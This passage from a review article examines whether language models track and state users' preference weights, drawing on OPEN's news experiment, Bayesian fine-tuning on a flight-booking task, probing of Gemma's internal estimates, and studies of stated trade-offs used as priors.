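The complete OPEN system still scored higher than open-ended questions with GPT-4 predicting. But this comparison changes both the questions and the predictor, and it has the same problem with starting points. The practical case for OPEN is easier to defend. A developer can inspect its weights to see how much each topic contributed to a prediction. Once GPT-4 has labelled the articles, each prediction also takes only a little arithmetic, which Handa and colleagues say is orders of magnitude less computation than running a large language model.

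### Did GPT-4 ask about them?

The evidence on asking questions is better because only the source of the pairwise questions changed. Both groups used the same Bayesian predictor and started from the same kind of prior. The questions that OPEN chose by expected information gain led to larger improvements than those GPT-4 wrote when asked for "the most informative" question.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this. Its instructions were to go for breadth and to ask about aspects of the person's preferences that earlier questions hadn't covered. This is a sensible way to find out which topics a reader likes, but it can make weights harder to find. If a reader has picked science over politics and food over sport, a good next question might be science against food, which returns to two topics already covered. A model that followed the prompt closely would avoid that question. GPT-4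 may have been unable to see that the comparison would be useful, or it may have been following the instructions.

One participant noticed the missing comparisons and said the questions should have been "comparing my previous choices together as well". Handa and colleagues cite this as evidence that GPT-4's pairwise questions failed to probe the weights. The comment fits the explanation from the prompt equally well.

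Handa and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 had the list of ten features when it wrote these questions. They say it did when describing the experiment, but say it had no explicit list when discussing the comments. The appendix contains two prompts, which may explain the conflict. The prompt for the group with the Bayesian predictor includes the list and an instruction to use its exact wording, while the prompt for the group with GPT-4 as predictor omits the list. If the researchers used the prompts as labelled, the main comparison of question-asking was fair in this respect, and the participant's complaint came from a different group, whose questions GPT-4 wrote without the list.

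The complaints about repetition concern the open-ended questions. One person wrote that the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question in the same way". Another felt that it ignored much of what they had said, as if it had its own "agenda". Handa and colleagues say that these users' transcripts support the complaints, but they did not count how many questions GPT-4 repeated or how many people this affected. GPT-4 also ran at temperature 0, which means it chose the most likely next word each time. This reduces variety and may have made repetition more common than in an ordinary chatbot. The open-ended questions still did best of all when GPT-4 made the predictions, so the repetition can't have ruined most of the conversations.

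Participants were not good at judging which questions had worked. Those who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions thought at first that the questions had covered their preferences well. They rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles, and their early confidence didn't correspond to higher accuracy. Participants rated all the methods as similarly demanding mentally, so OPEN's two-topic comparisons apparently took no more effort to answer.

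GPT-4 clearly helped by putting the Bayesian program's questions into words people could understand. The gains were much smaller when participants had to interpret OPEN's choices as raw feature values than when GPT-4 turned the same kind of question into ordinary language with example articles. One participant who saw the raw values reported being "thoroughly confused" before working out what to click.

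### Do the weights add anything to a ranking?

OPEN's case for tracking feature weights depends on the weights being useful. Handa and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rank the ten topics by importance, then using each person's ranking to predict their choices.

An order of topics has to be converted into numerical weights before it can be used to predict preferences, and they tried two ways of doing this. In a linear scheme, the weights fall by equal steps, such as 10, 9, 8. In an exponential scheme, they fall by a constant ratio, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4. With these weights, the second and third topics together outweigh the first in the linear scheme (9 + 8 is more than 10) but not in the exponential one (1/2 + 1/4 is less than 1). If the order is science, politics, celebrity news, the linear scheme therefore predicts that every reader will prefer the actor running for the senate,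 as Ana slightly did, while the exponential scheme predicts that every reader will prefer the telescope, as Ben did.

Handa and colleagues compared these predictions with two others based on what OPEN had learned by the end of the conversation. One used the full learned weights, and the other used only the topic ranking they implied. The full weights predicted people's choices better than either OPEN's ranking or the participants' own. Comparing OPEN's weights with its ranking is especially useful because both come from the same answers.

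Some of the loss, however, may come from failing to record dislikes rather than from omitting how much more one topic matters than another. OPEN's weights can be negative, but an order of importance doesn't show whether a person likes or dislikes a topic. Someone who can't stand sport might put it first, because it determines what they skip, or last, because they never read about it. An order with a plus or minus sign beside each topic would have been a stronger baseline.

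Handa and colleagues also infer that people's rankings are a poor guide to their actual preferences, and that instructions people write for a model will have the same weakness. The first inference follows from the result, at least for rankings of this kind. The second goes beyond the result, because people can write that they hate sport or read about politics only during elections, which they can't express in a bare ranking. The test measured how useful weights are for predicting choices. GPT-4 didn't estimate the weights in the test, so the result can't show that it estimates them badly.

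### How far does the result extend?

Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested OPEN only on news recommendation and only with pairwise questions, a fixed list of features and a single closed model. They call for tests with other models, subjects and groups of people. Their conclusion about "LMs" is therefore about GPT-4 as it was in early 2024, with one set of prompts. Much stronger models have since replaced it, including models that reason at length before they answer, which the prediction prompt did not allow GPT-4 to do. They posted the paper as a preprint on 8 March 2024. By February 2026 they had not revised it, and its record listed no journal or conference.

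No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants, but later studies have reused parts of it. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) uses the step that turns a language model's ranking into a prior. In its system, a model interviews a simulated tenant and ranks the features of a home, such as its rent and size. A Bayesian method then asks the tenant to compare pairs of homes in Madrid. By the end, the system ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly with the prior from the ranking and 60.5% with a fixed prior that the researchers wrote by hand. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.4 points, so there was no clear difference between the two priors. When the model stated the weights directly as numbers, accuracy was 48.8%, about the same as guessing.

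This is weak evidence about OPEN's ranking step. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that their fixed prior did well because it suited nearly all their simulated tenants, for example by favouring low rents. Their formula, like OPEN's, draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, but they draw only once, whereas OPEN uses many personas. In the formula as printed, the ranking influences how much rent matters at the start, but whether the tenant is assumed to prefer low or high rent is random.

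In September 2026, *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applied OPEN's particle filter and its use of expected information gain to choosing investments. It criticizes OPEN for taking its features from a language model's guess about the domain, since the weights may then belong to features that don't predict real decisions. The same criticism applies to the news experiment. If a reader chooses articles by their length or tone, no set of weights on GPT-4's ten topics will capture that preference. GUIDE instead builds its features and prior from data on investments and a survey of investors. It also uses free-text answers to update the same particles, so it combines open-ended answers with a Bayesian predictor, which the 2024 experiment did not do.

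With Claude Opus 4.7 handling the language, GUIDE gave simulated investors better recommendations after the first few questions than OPEN or a language model alone. According to Tiwari and colleagues, mixing different kinds of question made GUIDE's later recommendations less stable. GUIDE and OPEN differ in their features, priors and questions, so we can't attribute GUIDE's advantage to any one of these. Because the investors were simulated, we also don't know whether OPEN would still improve faster than a current language model at predicting what real people choose to read.

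## Do models update their estimate of a user's weights as choices come in?

In the news experiment, nobody knew the readers' true weights. Qiu, Sha and colleagues avoided this problem in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) by using a flight-booking task with simulated users. This let them calculate exactly what an ideal observer would learn from each choice. The model sees which flights a user chooses and has to improve its recommendations as the choices add up. It asks no questions about preferences, so a low score can't be due to badly chosen questions.

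### The flight task

Each simulated user has weights on four features of a flight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A positive weight on price means that the user prefers expensive flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature, and the experiment gives them all equal importance.

Each conversation has five rounds. In each round the model sees three flights and recommends one. The user then says whether the recommendation was right and names the flight they prefer, which is always the one with the highest linear utility. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it which answers were correct. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

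The ideal observer, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probability on all 624 sets of weights. These users always choose the flight their weights favor, so under Bayes' rule the assistant discards every set of weights that would have led to a different choice and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. After each update, it averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average.

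### One round by hand

Suppose there are only two possible users, Carla and Dan. Both want short, cheap flights, but Carla cares more about price and Dan cares more about duration. Carla's weights are −0.5 on duration and −1 on price, and Dan's are −1 on duration and −0.5 on price. Neither cares about departure time or stops. The task scales every feature from 0 to 1, and the scaled values are shown here in brackets.

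| | Duration | Price | Carla's utility | Dan's utility | Utility under the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 16 hr 6 min (0.8) | $190 (0.1) | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.675 |
| Flight 2 | 2 hr 27 min (0.1) | $730 (0.7) | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.600 |
| Flight 3 | 10 hr 15 min (0.5) | $640 (0.6) | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.825 |

The assistant gives Carla and Dan equal probability, so its average weights are −0.75 on both features and it recommends Flight 2. The user replies that they prefer Flight 1. Dan would have chosen Flight 2, so the assistant rules him out and uses Carla's weights from then on. In the real task, many of the 624 users would still be consistent with this choice, including one who cares only about price, and the assistant would need more choices to tell them apart.

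This update is much larger than the Bradley–Terry model would give. Extended to three options, that model makes the probability of choosing each flight proportional to e raised to the flight's utility. Carla would choose Flight 1 with probability 0.40, and Dan would choose it with probability 0.28, so the same choice would raise the probability that the user is Carla only from 0.5 to 0.59. The flight task is an easy test of tracking because each choice is completely reliable. It also tests only the proportions between weights, since doubling all of Carla's weights would change none of her choices.

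### Which models improved?

Qiu and colleagues give exact figures for the first and fifth rounds and show the rounds between as curves, which level off early for most models. These are the percentages of correct recommendations:

| | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
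| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The three smallest models gained at most two points, and they may not have learned anything from the first choice either. Always recommending the cheapest flight would score slightly above a third, because a user who cares only about price wants either the cheapest or the most expensive flight, never the one in the middle. A model could therefore score 36% or 37% by treating all users alike. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as an example of what models do without special training.

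The larger models did learn from the choices, contrary to the claim that models fail to update. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the human participants did, and Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 7 and 6. But they learned slowly. After five choices, Llama 3 70B had only reached the score that the ideal assistant had after one.

The human figures come from 720 people who played the booking assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. They improved significantly between the first round and the last but also fell far short of the ideal. When they had little evidence, many relied on simple rules such as picking the cheapest flight.

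Several changes to the test made little difference to the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, the only model on which Qiu and colleagues tried them. It scored 39% when prompted to reason step by step about each feature, 36% when the flights were given as numbers between 0 and 1, and 37% after thirty rounds instead of five. When the researchers picked sets of flights that revealed a lot about the user, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect, but Gemma's accuracy stayed about the same. Gemma also did worse the further a user's weights were from its initial estimate, as one would expect if it kept that estimate.

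Qiu and colleagues also gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, with a probability for each strength of preference on each feature. Gemma no longer had to track anything, only to decide, but it still scored 38%. Its low score in the main experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that it tracked preferences poorly, since even a nearly perfect estimate would hardly have raised that score. The main experiment measures tracking and deciding together, as the news experiment did with GPT-4.

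### Training on the ideal assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. They fine-tuned the three smallest models, except that they used the 9B version of Gemma. They generated ten conversations for each of the 624 users, 6,240 in all, and trained each model to reproduce the assistant's side. Training took about an hour per model on four Nvidia H100 processors.

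The study compared two teachers. One always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other, the Bayesian Assistant, often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Neither teacher chose which flights to show, so the training covered tracking the user's preferences and recommending a flight, but not deciding what to ask the user.

The table gives accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks that weren't part of the training, hotels and shopping. The last column is the Bayesian Assistant's score for flights and hotels. Shopping has no such assistant, so its last column is the score of the same model after training on shopping.

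| | Untuned | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights, Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights, Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels, Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
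| Shopping, Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

A teacher that makes mistakes works better than one that is always right, plausibly because the correct answer depends on weights that the conversation hasn't yet revealed. In the example with Carla and Dan, the correct answer in the first round is Flight 1 for Carla and Flight 2 for Dan, but nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two users at that point. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, though sometimes wrong, always follow from the choices so far, so the model has a consistent rule to learn.

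Qiu and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that mistakes help by preventing a model from memorizing answers. When they replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. They also tested whether the Bayesian teacher worked only because it started with the correct assumption that all users are equally common. The trained model still reached 66% with a teacher whose starting assumptions were the opposite of Gemma's.

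The training used the same 624 sets of weights as the test, so the models could have learned something about this particular population of users. The other tasks are a better check on whether they learned to track weights in general. The hotel task is similar to the flight task, with four features and the same kind of user, but its features are distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. The models kept most of their gain on hotels, and much of it when flights had anywhere from two to eight features.

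The shopping task is more realistic, with real products described in ordinary text, but it provides less evidence about weights. Each shopper wants a few specific features, such as a bed that is eco-friendly and has drawers, so a model can do well without estimating how much each feature matters. The Bayesian teacher's advantage was also smaller in this task, and it wasn't statistically significant for Qwen.

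### When people do the choosing

Simulated users who want long, expensive flights are as common in this task as those who want short, cheap ones. To test a more realistic mix, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, asked them to rate their preferences on the four features, and had each person choose one of three flights in each of five rounds.

The untuned models did well from the start and didn't improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a model that assumes this will often be right about someone it has learned nothing about. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this explanation by going back to simulated users and keeping only those whose weights real people had reported. Untuned Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. A good score here therefore doesn't show that a model is tracking the user's weights.

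The fine-tuned models improved as they saw more of a person's choices, and those with the Bayesian teacher stayed ahead of those trained on true answers. But they beat the untuned models in only some of the three families. People's choices matched the preferences they had just reported about 60% of the time, which limited how well any method could do. When the researchers instead scored the models on choices worked out from the reported preferences, the Bayesian-trained Gemma came out best. Untuned Gemma started ahead but got worse with each new round of choices.

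With human choosers, the fine-tuned models also did better than the Bayesian Assistant used to train them. Qiu and colleagues see this as a sign that language models handle inconsistent behaviour better, and they found the same pattern when simulated users chose at random between 10% and 60% of the time. But the Bayesian Assistant is poorly suited to real people, because one mistaken choice makes it permanently rule out their true weights. Qiu and colleagues didn't test an assistant built on the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for such mistakes.

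### Looking for the estimate inside the model

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined models' internal states to try to separate tracking a user's weights from making decisions. They used the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly the three versions of Gemma 2 9B.

The version trained with the Bayesian teacher recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers and near the chance level of one third for the untuned version. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the version trained on true answers, the figures were 48% and 26%, so a larger share of its errors were serious.

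Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to look for the feature weights themselves. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers (42 in this Gemma). A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results to predict a quantity. Researchers fit the coefficients on examples where they know the right answer, and leave the model unchanged. If such a simple formula can recover a quantity from the list, the model must represent it in a fairly direct form.

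Here the probe had to recover the Bayesian Assistant's posterior for each feature, for example a probability of 0.8 that the weight on price is −1 and 0.2 that it is −0.5. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the probe's output the decoded belief. They scored it by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior, which is 0 for a perfect match:

KL = sum of p × log(p/q)

where p is the assistant's probability for each possible weight and q is the probe's. If the probe gave 0.5 to each of those two weights, the divergence would be 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it gave 0.2 to all five possible weights, the divergence would be about 1.11.

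After four choices, the best decoded beliefs had an average divergence of 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained version and 0.40 for the one trained on true answers. Giving all five weights equal probability would have given a divergence of 0.77 for the number of stops and a little over 0.6 for the other features. The untuned version did about as badly. The estimates first became readable in roughly layers 15 to 25.

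This is the best evidence that the small untuned model lacked an estimate of the weights, rather than having one and failing to act on it. It isn't conclusive, because a linear probe would miss an estimate stored in a more complicated form. For this reason, Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on the information in the model.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the Bayesian-trained Gemma keeps a running estimate, as the Bayesian Assistant does, or computes a new one each time from all the earlier choices. They blocked the model's access to parts of the conversation. When each recommendation could draw only on the latest feedback, so that the model would have needed a running estimate, its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the final recommendation could draw directly on every earlier choice, but the steps in between could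 not build on each other, agreement fell only to 0.68. The model therefore seems to rely more on going back to the earlier choices than on updating an estimate each round, although both restrictions lowered agreement and neither matches how the model normally works.

### Having an estimate and failing to use it

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by changing the estimate and checking whether the recommendation changed with it. For instance, to make the model treat a user as someone who wants short flights, they averaged its internal states over the 500 training conversations with the strongest evidence for that preference. They then blended this average into the model's state during a new conversation, across eight successive layers and 33 consecutive positions in the text. Changing a single layer at a single position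 had no effect, which suggests that the estimate is spread over many places.

For each conversation, the researchers worked out whether the Bayesian Assistant would change its recommendation if its estimate were altered in the same way. The score averages how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have and how often it correctly kept its original recommendation. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 0.77, and the version trained on true answers scored 0.52. Adding random numbers of the same overall size changed almost no recommendations, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

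Next, they exchanged estimates between the two models. Giving the model trained on true answers the Bayesian-trained model's estimates raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse exchange lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The first exchange should have raised the weaker model's score to 0.77 if the models differed only in the quality of their estimates, and the second should have left the stronger model's score unchanged if they differed only in how they used an estimate. Neither happened, so training with the Bayesian teacher appears to have improved both the estimates and the model's use of them.

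In a simpler check that supports this, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the weights decoded by the probe into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This keeps the model's estimate of the weights but replaces its decision step. For the Bayesian-trained Gemma, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by only 0.02, to 0.86, so the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the model's estimate or the probe's reading of it. For the Gemma trained on true answers, agreement rose by 0.09, to 0.78, which shows that its estimate was more accurate than its recommendations suggested.

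This comparison has two limitations. First, Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and positions for their intervention to suit the Bayesian-trained model, so the other model might have responded better to different settings. Second, the results on how models use their estimates don't fully carry over to the other model families. The Bayesian-trained versions of Llama and Qwen agreed with the assistant more often than the versions trained on true answers, and their estimates were easier to decode. But changing the estimate had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Replacing Qwen's decision step with the formula helped both versions about equally, by 0.07 and 0.06, so there is little sign that the Bayesian teacher improved Qwen's use of the estimate.

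### What about the models of 2026?

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined only models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested larger models, but none trained to reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether their findings extend to such models. Nobody seems to have published flight-task results for the frontier models of 2026. Llama 3 70B already learned much more from five choices than Llama 3 8B did, so it would be unsafe to assume that today's models score near 40%.

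The nearest evidence on a current model comes from a different kind of inference. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about sports matches or patients and asked them to estimate hidden quantities, such as an athlete's strength. They compared the answers with those of a probabilistic program that a language model had written for each story. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger average error than the far smaller Llama 3 8B, but this could be because its assumptions differed from the programs' rather than because it reasoned badly. Training Llama on the programs' full posteriors reduced its error and worked better than training on the average of each posterior. The Bayesian teacher in the flight task provided only recommendations, so training on its uncertainty as well might work better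 there too.

*Trip+* (2026) tests travel planning by models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the best at producing feasible trips that met explicit requirements. The models did worse on softer preferences, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at satisfying a simulated traveller, with 0.52 out of 1. Like CoShop's score, this score doesn't show whether a model missed a preference or misjudged its weight.

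*Agentic-Priors* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to predict a person's choices. In one, the model is given the person's past choices and predicts the next one directly. In the other, the model supplies only a prior, such as how much people would typically pay for a feature, and a statistical program updates that prior as choices come in. Direct prediction was never significantly better than the second method and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. On most of the datasets, a prior based on the task description alone helped almost as much as one that also used information about the person. As with the cheap flights, the models mainly contributed what they had learned about people in general.

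## Can a model state a user's weights as numbers?

In the flight experiments, researchers had to infer a model's estimate of the user's weights from its recommendations or decode it from the model's internal states. It is simpler to have the model write its estimate down. In OPEN, GPT-4 ranked the features, but in other systems the model gives numbers. A developer can inspect these numbers, and a program can use them to score thousands of options.

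A model can either write a user's weights directly or make judgements in dollars from which a program computes them. Suppose a traveller says she wants a cheap flight but would pay somewhat more for a shorter one. The model could write weights of −0.6 on price and −0.4 on duration, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. Or it could judge the most she would pay for particular flights. If it judges that she would pay at most $300 for a five-hour flight and $210 for an otherwise identical eight-hour one, saving three hours is worth $90 to her, or $30 per hour.

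The direct weights are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on which flights are on sale. If fares run from $200 to $600 and durations from 2 to 12 hours, each extra dollar lowers a flight's score by 0.6/400 = 0.0015 and each extra hour lowers it by 0.4/10 = 0.04. An hour then counts as much as about $27 (0.04/0.0015). If the airline adds a $1,000 fare, each dollar counts half as much as before, and the same weights imply she would pay about $53 to save an hour.

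### Turning a description into weights

Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, had models write the weights directly. Their LISTEN-U algorithm works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's description of their priorities and writes a weight for each numerical feature.
2. A program scales the features from 0 to 1, calculates every option's linear utility and picks the highest.
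3. The model sees that option with its real price, times and any text description, criticizes it and writes new weights.
4. The program scores all the options again, and the last two steps repeat. The main experiments used 25 rounds.

The third step may help with the scaling problem, since the model can put more weight on price if a very expensive flight ranks first. But the user gives no input after the first description, so every revision depends on how the model interprets that description.

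A second algorithm, LISTEN-T, uses no weights. The model picks the best option from each of several random batches, then chooses among the winners. With 24 batches of 32, LISTEN-T covers at most 768 options, whereas LISTEN-U scores every available option.

Jovine and colleagues tested both algorithms on four tasks with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each task, one experienced person described their priorities and ranked a shortlist of the best options. An algorithm scored well if its final choice was high on that list. To measure how well a linear formula suited each task, the researchers also drew 10,000 sets of random weights and calculated how often the top-scoring option was on the shortlist, which they call "concordance". The last column below gives the chance that a randomly picked option is on the shortlist.

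| Task | Options | Shortlist | Concordance | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 33.6% | 5.6% |

LISTEN-U and LISTEN-T both tended to do better than picking at random, weighting all features equally, or having the model rank the whole list at once. LISTEN-U did best where concordance was high, while LISTEN-T was more reliable across the tasks.

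In three of the four tasks, random weights picked a shortlisted option no more often than a random choice did. A linear formula can fail to capture requirements like those of the Chicago traveller, who wanted to leave after 3:30 on Friday afternoon or else on the earliest flight on Saturday. A single weight on departure time makes later flights either always better or always worse, so it can't express both wishes. The traveller also refused to pay more than $400, but in a linear formula a convenient schedule can make up for any fare. Still, low concordance means only that few sets of weights work, and a good model might find one of them.

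Jovine and colleagues checked this explanation by rewriting the headphone shopper's strict requirements as preferences. Concordance rose to 24.4%, LISTEN-U improved significantly and LISTEN-T stayed about the same. However, the new description also changed the shopper's tastes. The original shopper preferred the cheaper of two equally good pairs, while the new one didn't care about price and liked heavier headphones, so the improvement may not come entirely from dropping the strict requirements.

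Another test removed the user's description from the prompt. Llama's tournament choices got worse on all four tasks, but Gemini's results showed no clear change in most settings. Gemini may have relied mainly on what anyone would want from a flight or a pair of headphones.

The description may also contain too little information. When four other people read it and chose for the user, many of their top choices weren't on the user's shortlist. If people can't reliably infer the user's choices from the description, a model probably can't recover precise weights from it either.

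### Do the numbers agree with each other?

LISTEN's score depends only on the final choice, so it doesn't show whether the weights were right. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), the same seven researchers later ran a more basic test of whether a model's judgements in dollars could all come from a single utility function.

After reading a user's priorities, the model had to answer two kinds of question about that user. In the first, it had to state the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, it saw two items with their prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

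Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360, and the model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for A and $380 for B. A is then worth $80 more than it costs and B $20 more, so B would need to be $60 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If the model's answer to the second question is that a $20 cut would be enough, its two answers differ by $40, or 14% of the average price. If its answer is that B could cost $10 more and still match A, the two kinds of question lead to different recommendations, A for the first and B for the second.

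Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times, and compared the average answers. For each user description, they then found the dollar values, one per item, that best matched all the answers. Because each item could take any value, a poor fit can't be due to choosing the wrong features or assuming a linear formula.

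The table gives the typical remaining error (root mean squared error) as a percentage of the average listed price. The last two columns show how many of the 48 pairs got significantly different answers from the two kinds of question, and how many got answers that clearly favoured opposite options.

| | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Different answers | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
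| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

No model was consistent. Five failed the overall test for all nine user descriptions, and Qwen failed for four. Qwen's answers to the same question seem to have varied more, which makes a real contradiction harder to tell from chance. It probably wasn't more consistent than the others, since its errors were among the largest.

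For flights and apartments, the errors were small enough that they would matter mainly when two options were close. The hotel errors were much larger, but Ford and colleagues warn against comparing the three domains directly. The hotel test had only three kinds of room, at prices from $100 to $1,000 a night, so three values had to match 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers in the flight test.

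The test also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at any price. A traveller with a fixed budget could give sensible answers and still fail it. People are also inconsistent about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask them the same questions, so the result doesn't show that models are worse than people. It does mean the weights a system computes can depend on which kind of question it asked.

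Weights inferred from a model's choices can be even less reliable. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had models from the Qwen3.5 family play patients and hospital staff. When one of these models rated criteria from 1 to 9, its ratings changed sensibly with the situation, such as rating overtime 1.7 to 3 points higher when the clinic was running late. But when the models chose between two plans for an emergency department, their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Knowing the plans' waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of these choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. In the other four, there is little evidence that the inferred weights reflect any trade-off between the two.

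### Using stated trade-offs as a prior

*Agentic-Priors* uses the model's stated weights only as a prior, so they don't have to be accurate if the user's own choices can correct them. For a survey of Swiss travellers, the model reads a short profile with facts such as age, income and trip purpose, then estimates how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. It also estimates how much extra they would pay to go by train or car instead of Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line, if time and cost were equal.

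If the model estimates that an hour of travel time is worth 30 francs to the user, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute is half the weight on a franc. Suppose the train takes 150 minutes and costs 40 francs, while Swissmetro takes 100 minutes and costs 60. Swissmetro saves 50 minutes, worth 25 francs, and costs 20 francs more, so it is better by 5 francs.

This gives the proportions between the weights but not their overall size, so the researchers set the size by making a cost difference of one standard deviation worth one unit of utility. If a standard deviation is 50 francs, Swissmetro's lead is 5/50 = 0.1, and the traveller picks it over the train with probability σ(0.1), about 0.52. A Bayesian program then places a bell curve around each weight to allow for error.

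The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-32B on seven datasets, using 100 people from each. Six datasets come from surveys in which people chose between described options, and the seventh, from London, records real trips. The table shows the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the program had seen any of the person's choices.

| | Uninformed prior | Model told about the task | Model told about the task and person | Worth in surveyed people |
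|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 10 |
| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 6 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 12 |

With both kinds of information, the stated prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The gains were largest on the two travel datasets, partly because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there.

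The last column gives the number of other people a researcher would have to survey before a prior fitted to their choices did better than the stated prior on log-loss. Log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the option the person chose, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A probability of 0.5 gives a log-loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The number of people needed was about 6 to 40 on log-loss. On accuracy, it was about six at most, except on beer, where it was about 65.

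Most of this value came from the model's knowledge of the task. Adding facts about the person raised accuracy on Swiss travel, London travel and beer but lowered it on the other four datasets, though only the drop on credit cards was statistically significant. The priors fitted to surveys also gained little from the same facts, except on London travel and beer, so the facts may be weak predictors of what a person will choose. They were mostly background details such as age and income and didn't include what the person wanted, so this experiment doesn't show how well the model would turn a conversation into weights.

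The model's ranges were also far too narrow. On the Swiss data, the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off and used the ranges to set the width of the prior. They had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the program learned as quickly as it did with a fixed width. With the original ranges, log-loss after six choices was 0.842, compared with 0.624 for the fixed width. For example, if the model values an hour at 25 to 35 francs and the traveller would pay 60, the program needs many choices to correct the prior.

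Asking the model the same question eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't solve the problem, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong about the traveller.

### When are stated weights useful?

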